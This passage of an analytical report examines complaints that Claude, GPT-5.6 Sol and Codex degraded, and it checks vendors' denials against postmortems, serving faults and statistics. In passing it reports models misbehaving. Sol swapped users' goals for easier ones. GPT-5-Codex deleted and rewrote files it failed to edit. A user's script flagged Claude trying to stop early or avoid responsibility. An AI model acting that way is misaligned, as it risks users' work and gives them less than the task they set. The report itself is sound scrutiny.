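√(0.833 × 0.167 / 6 + 0.683 × 0.317 / 30) ≈ 0.174,

or 17.4 points. The reported drop is smaller than one standard error, and the usual convention asks for about two before treating a difference as real. The 95% range runs from a fall of about 49 points to a rise of about 19. This is a rough calculation, since six tasks are too few for the formula to work well. It also probably overstates the error, because 68.3% of 30 tasks is 20.5 tasks, which implies that the benchmark gives partial credit, and partial credit makes scores vary less. But even with half the error,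 the drop would come to only 1.7 standard errors.

The calculation also favors BridgeMind because it treats both sets of tasks as equally hard. If Calcraft's scores are comparable with the headline figures, Claude averaged about 64% on the 24 added tasks and 85.4% on the original six, so most of the apparent drop would come from a harder test.

None of this clears Anthropic, because a test with a standard error of 17 points would usually miss a real decline of 10. Techzine reports that Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, answered the wider complaints by saying that Anthropic does not weaken its models to cope with peak loads. BridgeMind's figures neither support nor contradict that denial. Shihipar also conceded that changes in presentation affect how people perceive performance. His colleague Boris Cherny gave the example of a decision to show users less of Claude's thinking, which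 he said had no effect on how the model worked. If that is right, some users may have thought Claude was reasoning less because they saw less of its reasoning. But Cherny also acknowledged changes to Claude's default reasoning effort, which can affect the answers themselves.

### Complaints about GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available on July 9, 2026, and complaints followed within days. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *5.6 SOL should be renamed 5.6 SOL drift edition*, Pimpcat wrote that Sol lost track of constraints, apologized and then made the same kind of mistake again. Another participant cancelled two $200 subscriptions. A third found Terra, the cheaper version of GPT-5.6, at least twice as good as GPT-5.5 when given detailed instructions. Much of the thread compares the new model with GPT-5.5, and a new model can be worse than the old one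 at a particular job even if nobody has changed it since its release.

One participant, who compares ChatGPT's behavior under different conditions as a hobby, did describe a decline over time. On July 14 and 15, this user found that Sol kept replacing the original goal with an easier one and that its corrections introduced new errors. After a night's break, the first one or two replies seemed normal, but the problems returned by about the fifth or sixth exchange. That sounds more like a weakness in longer conversations than a change to the model, though it does not rule out a change.

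The same user ran each scenario twice to check that a result was reproducible. Two runs are a weak check, because a model that fails at random 30% of the time will fail both runs of a given scenario 9% of the time. Someone who tries ten scenarios then has a 61% chance of finding at least one "reproducible" failure in a model that has not changed.

Codex, however, had changed. *The 272K Reality* (Vaughan, 2026) used reports from Codex users to date a cut in Sol's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. On July 13 the window went from 372,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) to 272,000, of which Codex made 95% available. The change was silent, because some users had already worked with the smaller window for five days when release notes on July 18 described the new figure as a correction. Codex now shortened long conversations sooner, so a user with a big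 project could reasonably have found Sol more forgetful.

Codex also became slower. One user's daily figures, which Vaughan reproduces, show that the average request took 17.95 seconds on July 12 and 59.26 seconds a week later. The user described this as performance falling to 30.3%, which is the first time divided by the second. That percentage can sound like a loss of ability, but the figures don't measure whether the answers were right.

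OpenAI's statements in July left open whether the quality of Sol's answers had changed. On July 12 Sottiaux announced changes to make Sol "more efficient across the board", so that people would use up less of their allowance. In the same post he temporarily lifted a usage limit and promised to reset allowances, both of which would have added to the load just as the slowdown began. Two days later Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, praised the team that runs the models and warned that there might be "some hiccups soon". By the end of July OpenAI had described using Sol to analyze live traffic and retune the serving system for different kinds of request. Neither Sottiaux nor Altman promised in these posts that the answers would stay as good. If "more efficient" implies a denial that quality suffered, the denial remains unresolved, because no one ran the same tasks before and after July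 12 in a way that could settle it.

The first complaints about GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, were about access. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that OpenAI first released Astra only to certain enterprise customers, and that Pro subscribers, who pay the most, filled the replies to OpenAI staff's launch posts with protests. Altman apologized for the delay, and other paying customers later got access. He was not denying a decline in the model, so his apology contains no denial to test.

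Astra's launch set users up for disappointment. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that artificial general intelligence had effectively arrived, and Astra scored 100% on a hacking benchmark where GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 5.5%. But OpenAI restricted those hacking abilities to a small group of trusted defenders. A subscriber who had read about the scores would therefore get a more limited product than the headlines suggested, even if OpenAI never changed it after release. No before-and-after test has settled whether Astra's answers also got worse in its first weeks.

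People would complain about a popular model very often even if it had not changed, so thousands of complaints do not by themselves establish a change. A sudden cluster of complaints about one product, with dates and examples that others can rerun, deserves more attention than a general feeling that a model has got worse. But a complaint can be valid even when false alarms are common. While BridgeMind was publishing its faulty comparison, Claude Code had real faults, and many of the people complaining about it were right.

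## Serving faults behind complaints about Claude and Codex

In August 2024, two months after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, many users complained that it had got worse. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* describes a popular Reddit post claiming that Claude "absolutely got dumbed down recently". The poster said Claude now forgot tasks quickly and struggled with basic coding. One user blamed "the Web UI", the browser version of Claude.

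Alex Albert, who worked on developer relations at Anthropic, replied that the company had made "no changes to the 3.5 Sonnet model or inference pipeline". The inference pipeline is the serving system. Willison (2024) reproduces a longer version of the statement, in which Albert added that an "initial investigation" did not show any widespread issues.

Albert's denial covered the weights and the machines that ran them, but not the app or its system prompt, which Anthropic had just begun to publish. A change to the browser version could therefore have caused the complaints without making his statement false.

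The best outside evidence from that month is Aider's *Sonnet seems as good as ever* (2024), which charts every comparable run of its code-editing benchmark since Sonnet's launch. Scores typically vary by about 2% between runs with identical prompts, and Aider saw no noteworthy decline beyond that. But this evidence has the same gap. Aider ran the benchmark through the API, and it pointed out that the results would not capture changes to the web chat.

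Anthropic's status page entry *Elevated error rates on 3.5 Sonnet and 3 Opus* (2024) reports that a problem at an infrastructure provider made requests fail earlier in the month, on August 8, and that free users lost access for a while. Failed requests are a different problem from bad answers, so this incident doesn't contradict Albert.

Nothing published since has settled whether Albert was right, though two later admissions make his statement look weaker. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that it "often" makes changes to run its models more efficiently. If it worked the same way in 2024, two months without any change to the serving system would have been unusual. Anthropic also discovered in December 2024 that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most likely next word. It has not said when that fault began. If the fault already existed in August 2024, Albert could have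 truthfully said that nothing had changed even though some answers were worse than they should have been.

Anthropic had made a broader denial in April 2024, when users complained about Claude 3. Willison (2024) quotes the company's Jason Clinton, who said that the model file never changed and that tens of thousands of identical servers all ran it with the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," Clinton wrote. The file may well have stayed the same, but in August 2025 the systems around Claude's weights had three separate faults.

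### How the reported scope grew

Many users already suspected that summer that Anthropic was struggling to meet demand. The company had announced weekly limits on subscribers' use of Claude, and VentureBeat reports that it gave system capacity as a reason. Tech.co's *New Rate Limit Introduced For Anthropic’s Claude* says the limits were due to take effect on August 28.

On August 29 Anthropic announced that its flagship model, Claude Opus 4.1, had given worse answers to some requests from the evening of August 25 until early on August 28. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) preserves the notice. Anthropic blamed an update to its serving software, which it had since reversed for Opus 4.1, and said it had found the same problem in Opus 4. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, counted 56.5 hours of degradation and thought the case notable because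 such complaints often prove unfounded.

On September 9 Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) disclosed two more faults and called both resolved. One had affected "a small percentage" of requests to Sonnet 4, and the other had affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. Three days later Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of models. It published its postmortem on September 17, and the two accounts differ considerably:

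| | Notice of September 9 | Postmortem of September 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | Two | Three |
| Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers | "A small percentage" | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Claude Code users who met this fault | Not given | About 30%, at least once |
| Models | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, with Opus 4.1 under investigation | Also Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and probably Opus 3 |
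| Services | Anthropic's own apps and API | Also Amazon's and Google's clouds, at much lower rates |
| End of the misrouting | September 4 | September 16 to 18, depending on the service |

The number of faults grew by less than the table suggests. The extra one was almost certainly the fault Anthropic had announced on August 29, because the dates for Opus 4.1 match. But the August notice mentioned only the two Opus models, and the postmortem shows that the same fault kept corrupting some of Sonnet 4's answers until September 2, three days after Anthropic had marked the incident resolved.

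The phrase "a small percentage" fairly described the share of requests affected over most of the month, but it gave readers little idea of how many people the fault had affected. If each new conversation has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a programmer who starts 45 conversations has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30). At the worst hour's rate of 16%, two conversations give nearly the same chance.

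Anthropic also called the misrouting resolved too early, on September 9. It had begun deploying the fix on September 4, but the fix did not reach all of its own platform and Google's cloud until September 16. Amazon's cloud followed by September 18. The postmortem is dated September 17, so Anthropic must have either expected the Amazon date or added it later.

Anthropic's September 9 notice listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected by the second fault. In the September 17 postmortem, Anthropic said only that Sonnet 4 might have been affected, because its engineers had been unable to reproduce the fault on that model.

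*Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late*, an angry customer's blog post from September 9, 2025, demands change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times, and suggests that Anthropic may have lowered quality on purpose and lied about it. The postmortem supplied many of those percentages and dates eight days later. The blogger also complained that Opus 4.1 had lost track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words. Anthropic has reported no fault in Opus 4.1 between August 28 and the postmortem, so if the failure happened in September, it remains unexplained.

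### How the three faults worked

The misrouting began on August 5, when some ordinary, shorter requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a planned version of Sonnet 4 with a million-token context window. These requests got worse answers, though Anthropic does not explain why servers for long texts handled short ones badly. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers. This sent many more short requests to the long-context servers, and the worst hour came on August 31.

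Anthropic's routing is also "sticky", so follow-up messages tend to go to the server that handled the earlier ones. One programmer could therefore get poor answers throughout a long session while a colleague noticed nothing. On Amazon's cloud the misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%, so customers' experiences could also differ depending on which company sold them the model.

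The corrupted output began on August 25, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Users might see a Thai greeting in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in a program. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The compiler fault involved one bug that had been hiding another. Before the serving system picks Claude's next token at random, it keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. Claude's models are too large for a single chip, so the probabilities are spread over many chips, which must coordinate to find the highest ones.

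In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token when a customer set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at zero the system should always choose the most likely one. Rounding caused the error because the models computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, ran some steps with more precise 32-bit numbers to save time.

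In a simplified example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.4012, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. One step records the highest probability as 0.4012. The next step keeps only tokens that reach that figure, but it reads the rounded values, so it discards the most likely token and the system has to choose among less likely ones.

Anthropic added a workaround. On August 26, 2025, it deployed code that fixed the rounding problem, and it removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been masking a bug in the method the servers used to find the most likely tokens. This method was approximate, for speed, and should have made mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they do little harm. But for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, it sometimes returned completely wrong results.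 For example, after "The capital of France is", the system could drop "Paris" and continue with something else.

This bug appeared or disappeared depending on what the chip had computed just before and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on September 4. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. It then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which made its servers slightly less efficient.

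None of the three faults altered Claude's weights, so a denial limited to the weights would have held.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Before fully releasing a change to its servers, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the change, and deploys it to a small group. Anthropic conceded that these evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding benchmark that scores only the finished program would give full marks even if Claude had made a syntax error and corrected it along the way.

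Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the search, because engineers have limited access to conversations that users have not reported. The complaints were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected them with that day's routing change.

Averages are another problem. Suppose that Sonnet 4 gets 80% of a test's questions right on a correct server and only 40% on a wrong one, which would be a terrible decline for anyone who met it. (Anthropic has not published the real figures.) If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server, the average score is

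0.992 × 80% + 0.008 × 40% = 79.68%.

The score falls by about a third of a point. To notice such a fall, a tester would have to compare two runs and find a difference larger than chance usually produces. By the usual convention of two standard errors, this takes an enormous number of questions:

| Share sent to the wrong server | Average score | Fall in points | Questions needed in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
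| None | 80.00% | – | – |
| 0.8% | 79.68% | 0.32 | About 126,000 |
| 16% | 73.60% | 6.40 | About 350 |

Even with that many questions, the tester would miss the fall about half the time. A test of a few hundred questions had a reasonable chance of catching the misrouting in the worst hour of August 31, but almost none in the first three weeks. The test also had to use the same routing as customers' requests. Engineers who sent their questions directly to a server they knew was set up correctly would never see the fault.

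The same arithmetic limits how well Aider's graph can test Albert's 2024 denial. The scores vary by about 2% from run to run, so the graph is good evidence against a large decline in the API, but it could not have revealed a fault as rare as the early misrouting.

A test for one symptom can be much more sensitive. A model that is working properly almost never puts Thai characters into an English answer, so a single case is suspicious. If a fault caused this in one answer out of 1,000, 3,000 test answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one example. Anthropic has added checks for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

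The benchmarks failed to catch the faults, but Anthropic told The Decoder in September 2025 that feedback from users had helped it identify and prioritize them.

### The denial about demand

Anthropic denied in both September documents that it had weakened Claude to cope with demand. On September 9 it said that it never "intentionally" degrades quality because of demand "or other factors", which Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, read as an answer to accusations that it was lowering quality to save money. In the postmortem it dropped "intentionally" and blamed the reported problems on "infrastructure bugs alone".

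The faults look like accidents. Sending short requests to servers meant for million-token texts is an unlikely way to save computing power, and inserting Thai into English answers doesn't save money. Anthropic has published the dates of the deployments that introduced two of the faults. The usage limits also fit an innocent explanation better than the blogger thought, because a company that limits use has less need to save computing power by weakening its answers.

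Efforts to save time did contribute to the faults, though. A speed optimization corrupted the output, and the approximate method for finding the most likely tokens was also meant to save time. As far as anyone knows, Anthropic had not decided to accept worse answers for the sake of speed. But without the word "intentionally", the denial comes close to a claim that server load had no influence at all, which is harder to defend.

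Outsiders could not check the denial, because Anthropic published only a summary of its records. Comparing Claude's answers at busy and quiet hours would not have helped much in late August. The share of misrouted requests also changed from hour to hour, so a tester could not have known whether worse answers came from a deliberate cut in quality or from the routing fault.

The word "alone" is also too strong, because it covers every complaint users made, and some people complain about models that have not changed. Anthropic's denial about demand is unresolved, although the evidence the company published favors its account.

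### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

OpenAI received similar complaints about Codex in the fall of 2025, around the September 15 release of GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming. Its staff saw no immediate sign of a decline in their own use or in the main product figures, but they investigated anyway. Tibo (2025) published the results with the Codex team on October 31 in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*. (Tibo is Thibault Sottiaux, who announced the efficiency changes to GPT-5.6 Sol the following summer.) They had found no "conclusive large issue" that would explain a steady decline. They believed that several smaller faults had combined with changes in behavior over time, and that new features had encouraged some of those changes.

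The team first improved the command that Codex users type to send feedback, so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. OpenAI then moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers. Until then, staff who found nothing wrong might have been using a slightly different product. Engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a system on or off, to leave fewer places where a fault could go unnoticed. A small group spent Monday to Friday thinking up possible causes and testing them one at a time.

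The team found no support for several of these ideas. They ran evaluations on every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onward and on two months of changes to the prompts, and found no decline from either. They reviewed more than 100 changes to the API that carries Codex's requests and compared the exact tokens that reached the model over several months. The only difference was two extra line breaks around the list of tools, which they concluded did no harm.

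OpenAI found signs of slight problems on some older machines and took them out of service. The evidence came from separate evaluations of each type of hardware and from statistical models the team trained to predict whether people kept using Codex from one hour to the next, based on factors such as their software version, the time of day and the machines that served them. Tibo and the team did not publish how much worse the answers from those machines had been.

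Long sessions were another cause. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex replaces it with the model's own summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and evaluations confirmed that Codex did worse the more often it happened in a session. This was partly because Codex was summarizing its own summaries. If each summary kept 90% of the important details, 59% would remain after five rounds. The team changed the procedure to avoid repeated summarizing and added a warning that advises users to start new conversations when they can.

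The team also found a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the model's choice of tokens so that its output fits a required structure. The bug led the model into sequences unlike those in its training data, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. In one example, an English code explanation ended in Korean. The symptom resembles the Thai characters in Anthropic's case, though the causes were different. OpenAI estimated that the bug had affected less than 0.25% of sessions, which is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.8% of requests because a session can contain many requests.

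Other problems came from the model's behavior. When GPT-5-Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted and rewrote the file, which could lose work if the process was interrupted. It also retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits. Meanwhile, users were connecting more outside tools to Codex, and OpenAI's evaluations favored simpler setups.

The team did not estimate how many complaints each cause explained or say whether the model's weights had changed since September. OpenAI had announced on September 23 that it planned to update the GPT-5-Codex "snapshot" regularly, although the word normally means a fixed version. Its changelog lists no such update until November 6, when a new version brought more reliable file edits and fewer destructive actions.

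### The slowdown that Fitch traced

The investigation missed at least one fault, which greatly slowed some of the commands that Codex ran on users' computers. John Zachary Fitch, a developer outside OpenAI, describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* how he found it in January 2026.

Programs often rely on libraries, shared collections of code for common jobs such as multiplying large tables of numbers. On some computers, settings called environment variables specify where these libraries are. As a security measure, Codex deleted these settings from its own environment when it started, so the commands it launched did not receive them. A scientific program might then fail to find its fast math library, or the software for using the graphics chip, and use something slower without an error message. The same program ran normally when the user started it by hand.

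In Fitch's test of a math library, the task took about 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, so the fault made it 11.3 times slower. He also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work on graphics chips, but gives no individual timings.

OpenAI confirmed the core of Fitch's account. In the release notes for Codex 0.80.0, it wrote that the missing settings were causing "10x+ performance regressions" and thanked Fitch for his investigation in GitHub issue 8945. OpenAI's fix removed the security measure from the command-line program. In explaining the fix, the engineer cited Fitch's issue and an earlier one, number 8472, and said OpenAI had introduced the measure as a precaution rather than in response to a known threat. The deleted code also shows that Codex skipped the measure in debug builds, the versions programmers use to find faults, so an engineer who tried to reproduce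 the slowdown in one would have found nothing wrong.

The October investigation could easily have missed this slowdown, because Tibo and the team examined delays in OpenAI's own systems and these delays happened on customers' machines. Their evaluations included the affected versions of Codex, but would have revealed the fault only if the test computers depended on the missing settings and somebody compared how long the commands took. The slowdown might explain some of the cases in which the model kept retrying tasks with longer time limits, though nobody has shown that it does.

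Fitch makes larger claims that OpenAI has not confirmed. He writes that its specialist team "investigated for weeks" and gave up without finding the root cause, and that the fault was the main obstacle to getting Codex to manage other agents effectively. OpenAI describes about a week of full-time work, after which it set up a permanent team to monitor Codex's performance. Neither the release notes nor the fix mentions managing other agents. Fitch also writes that he "shipped the upstream fix", but the release notes attribute the code change to OpenAI's Michael Bolin. Fitch's page lists skills under the heading "Recruiter-Relevant", so he had a reason to present the discovery as important.

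The dates limit how much the fault can explain. According to Fitch, the first affected version came out on October 1, about two weeks after the release at the center of the complaints. The fault also slowed only certain setups, and most programmers do not ask Codex to run heavy numerical work. It therefore does not contradict OpenAI's statement that it had found no single large cause for a general decline. OpenAI's broader explanation, that smaller causes combined to produce the complaints, is unresolved because its list of causes was incomplete and it has not published how much each cause contributed.

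## Settings and instructions changed around the model in Claude Code

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic faced a new wave of complaints, most of them about Claude Code. It eventually traced the problems to a setting, a bug and a line of instructions in the harness, not to the serving system, which had been the cause in 2025. Until then, its staff had answered the complaints with explanations that were mostly accurate but incomplete.

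### Laurenzo's complaint

On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint about Claude Code on the code-hosting site GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that a LinkedIn post connected her to the GitHub account. She wrote that Claude had regressed too far to be trusted with complex engineering. TechRadar (2026) quotes her as saying that every senior engineer on her team had reported similar experiences.

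The programmer Ben Vanik posted a long statistical analysis that supported the complaint, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude wrote it from Vanik's logs of four projects from January 30 to April 1. The logs contain 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of thinking and 234,760 tool calls, which are the model's requests to read a file, edit it or run a command.

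| | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edited | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

By March, Claude was making a third of its edits without having recently read the file. It sometimes inserted new code between a comment and the function the comment described.

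The analysis also estimated how much Claude was thinking. Between March 5 and 12, the text of Claude's thinking gradually disappeared from the logs, but each thinking block still carried a signature, a string of characters. While both were visible, the signature's length had closely tracked the length of the thinking (correlation 0.971 over 7,146 blocks). By this measure, the median block shrank by 67%, from about 2,200 characters in the days up to February 8 to about 720 in late February. After March 12 it was about 600. VentureBeat (2026) describes a viral April 7 post which said that someone had measured Claude as 67% "dumber". That figure probably came from this estimate, which measures the length of Claude's thinking, not the quality of its work.

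The analysis inferred from these figures that shorter thinking had caused the worse work, and that hiding the thinking had kept users from noticing. It also suggested that Anthropic was rationing thinking when its servers were busy.

The evidence for rationing is weak. After March 8, thinking was about 18% shorter outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what users had suspected. The analysis instead cited greater variation through the day, with the ratio of the highest hourly median to the lowest growing from 2.6 to 8.8. But the highest median comes from an hour with only 13 blocks of thinking. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the ratio is again about 2.6.

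The rest of the analysis is stronger, but Vanik's work had changed along with Claude's behavior. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March he began running five to ten or more, across ten projects, and his monthly API requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. The early period is also a poor baseline because it begins in January, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and, judging by the published percentages, contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with almost 15,000 in the last period.

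One of the most widely repeated figures comes from a script Vanik wrote to catch Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility, which looked for phrases such as "good stopping point". It was triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he added each phrase in response to an incident, and the earlier zero may partly reflect that he had not yet written the script. The counts also don't add up to 173, since those by category total 149 and those by day total 176.

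These problems make it hard to say how much Claude declined, but they do not explain the whole pattern. In mid-February, before Vanik expanded his work, Claude was already reading much less before each edit.

### The replies from Anthropic's staff

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but disputed its main conclusion. He said the change that hid Claude's thinking affected only the display and "does not impact thinking itself". If so, the missing text was not evidence that Claude was thinking less.

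This addressed only part of the analysis. Most of the estimated fall in thinking had happened by late February, when every thinking block in Vanik's logs was still visible, so hiding the text could not have caused that part of the fall.

Cherny also named two changes that probably had affected users. Opus 4.6 switched to adaptive thinking by default on February 9, and Anthropic lowered its default reasoning effort to medium in early March. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that with adaptive thinking, the model decides on each request whether to think, and may skip thinking on some turns of a conversation. The timing of the February change fits the decline in Vanik's logs much better than that of the March change. Cherny advised users who wanted more thinking to raise the effort setting themselves.

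About five hours later, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, he gave a user a different diagnosis. He wrote that he had read five of the user's transcripts and that every request had been sent at high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. He said Claude had made up details such as a version number and a list of software packages on turns with "zero reasoning emitted", while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He added that his team was investigating, and he suggested turning off adaptive thinking in the meantime.

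One person who tried this reported a huge improvement, while another kept getting poor results. Several asked why the GitHub complaint was still closed if Cherny was acknowledging a possible fault elsewhere. Another reader defended him, pointing out that he had received new data between the two replies. Anthropic's later postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, so it neither confirms nor retracts his diagnosis.

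Cherny replied "This is false" on X to the accusation that Anthropic had secretly "nerfed" Claude Code. He said that Anthropic had lowered the default because users complained that Claude used too many tokens, and that it had announced the change in the changelog and in a dialog shown when users opened the program.

His colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote on April 11 that Anthropic does not "degrade" its models to better serve demand, and that it had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reports that Anthropic also denied that the lower effort was related to a shortage of computing power or to Mythos, its larger unreleased model.

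### Lower reasoning effort

Anthropic's postmortem, published on April 23, described three changes. Cherny had already acknowledged the earliest. Anthropic had launched Opus 4.6 with high effort as the default, and advised customers to try medium if the model was overthinking. In Claude Code, some users found that Claude thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. On March 4 Anthropic made medium the default.

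Anthropic had seen the slight loss of intelligence in its tests beforehand, but misjudged how much its customers would mind. A small average loss can also hide a large loss for some people. Suppose that 90% of test tasks are easy and unaffected, while success on the hard 10% falls from 60% to 40%. The overall score drops by only two points, but Claude succeeds a third less often for a programmer who gives it only hard tasks.

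Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the effort setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium. It later called the change to medium "the wrong tradeoff" and said it restored high effort on April 7.

That date was right only for some customers. According to Claude Code's changelog, the April 7 release restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers, people who paid through the API, and those who used Claude through other companies' clouds. Individual Pro and Max subscribers had to wait longer. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) lists their return to high effort on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 among that week's improvements, and claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026) dates the release that made the change to April 22.

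A Max subscriber who kept using Opus 4.6 and never changed the setting therefore had medium effort for seven weeks, rather than the five that the postmortem implies. Anthropic said it had resolved all three issues by April 20, but these subscribers had medium effort until April 22.

### Deleted reasoning

The second change was meant to make it cheaper to return to an old conversation. Like Codex, Claude Code resends the earlier conversation with each request, including Claude's earlier thinking. Anthropic keeps a temporary cache of the work already done so that it doesn't have to process all this text again each time. After a long enough pause, the cache expires, and Anthropic has to process everything again for the next request.

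On March 26 Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old thinking when a user returned after more than an hour, so that there would be less text to process. The program was supposed to do this once and then keep all new thinking as usual. Because of a bug, it repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block of thinking.

Claude might spend a morning working out that it must not rename a function because a payroll program depends on it. When the programmer returns from lunch, Claude can still see the files it has edited, but it can no longer see why it left the function alone. It may then rename the function, or work out the reason again and forget it a few minutes later. If she sends a message while Claude is using a tool, even the thinking behind its current step can disappear.

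Users reported this as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug also made later requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances unusually fast.

The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and few tests include a pause that long. An experiment running only inside Anthropic also made the bug harder to reproduce. Another change, to how Claude Code displayed thinking, unintentionally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had.

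Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on April 10. It later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The postmortem does not estimate how many sessions the bug affected, although Anthropic had published such figures for the 2025 faults. Without that estimate, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the complaints this bug explains.

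### A limit of 25 words

On April 16 Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. To shorten its output, the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. The instruction also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic did not explain how the limit harmed the code. One likely reason is that a model often uses the text between tool calls to note what it has found and what to check next. A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) similarly argued that an instruction not to narrate led Claude to skip the commentary that would have exposed its mistakes.

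Anthropic had tested the new prompt for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations it chose. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model's success rate fell from 80% to 77%, separate test runs would need about 1,500 tasks each for the difference to reach two standard errors. The 3% figure also came from only one evaluation out of a broad set, so it does not measure how much worse Claude Code became overall.

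The Reddit user said that the prompt still contained brevity instructions after Anthropic announced it had removed the numerical limit. But the user cited the words "short and concise", a separate request for brevity that Anthropic could have left in place when it deleted the limit.

### The denials and changes in order

The three changes started and ended on different dates and affected different users. A programmer who worked without long breaks might never encounter the deletion bug, and one who had explicitly set high effort would not notice the new default. Anthropic said the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, which was hard at first to distinguish from ordinary complaints.

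| 2026 | In Claude Code | In public |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default for Opus 4.6 | – |
| March 4 | Default effort falls to medium | Changelog entry and dialog |
| March 26 | Deletion bug begins | No changelog entry |
| April 2 | Medium effort and the bug both active | Laurenzo files her complaint |
| Early April | Both still active for many users | Cherny points to the display, adaptive thinking and lower effort |
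| April 7 | High effort returns for business and API customers | Changelog entry |
| April 10 | Anthropic fixes the bug | No changelog entry |
| April 11 | Pro and Max users still on medium | Shihipar denies degrading models to serve demand |
| April 16 | Word limit begins | No changelog entry |
| April 20 | Word limit ends | – |
| April 22 | High effort returns for Pro and Max users | Release notes |
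| April 23 | – | Postmortem describes all three changes |

When Cherny answered Laurenzo, a bug neither had mentioned was making Claude forget its own reasoning. Cherny may not have known about it, because Anthropic was still looking for the cause around that time. Shihipar's statement is harder to excuse, because Anthropic had released a fix for a serious fault one day before he said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality. He may not have known about the fix, but Anthropic did, and it did not tell the public for another 12 days.

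The bug doesn't confirm Laurenzo's whole analysis, however, because it began on March 26, after most of the changes in Vanik's logs. The logs end on April 1, so the later word limit cannot have affected them. The dates don't align closely with Anthropic's three causes, although InfoQ wrote that the symptoms in the analysis do. Of the changes Anthropic has acknowledged, only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain the February decline, and nobody has published a test of whether it did.

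### Which statements held up

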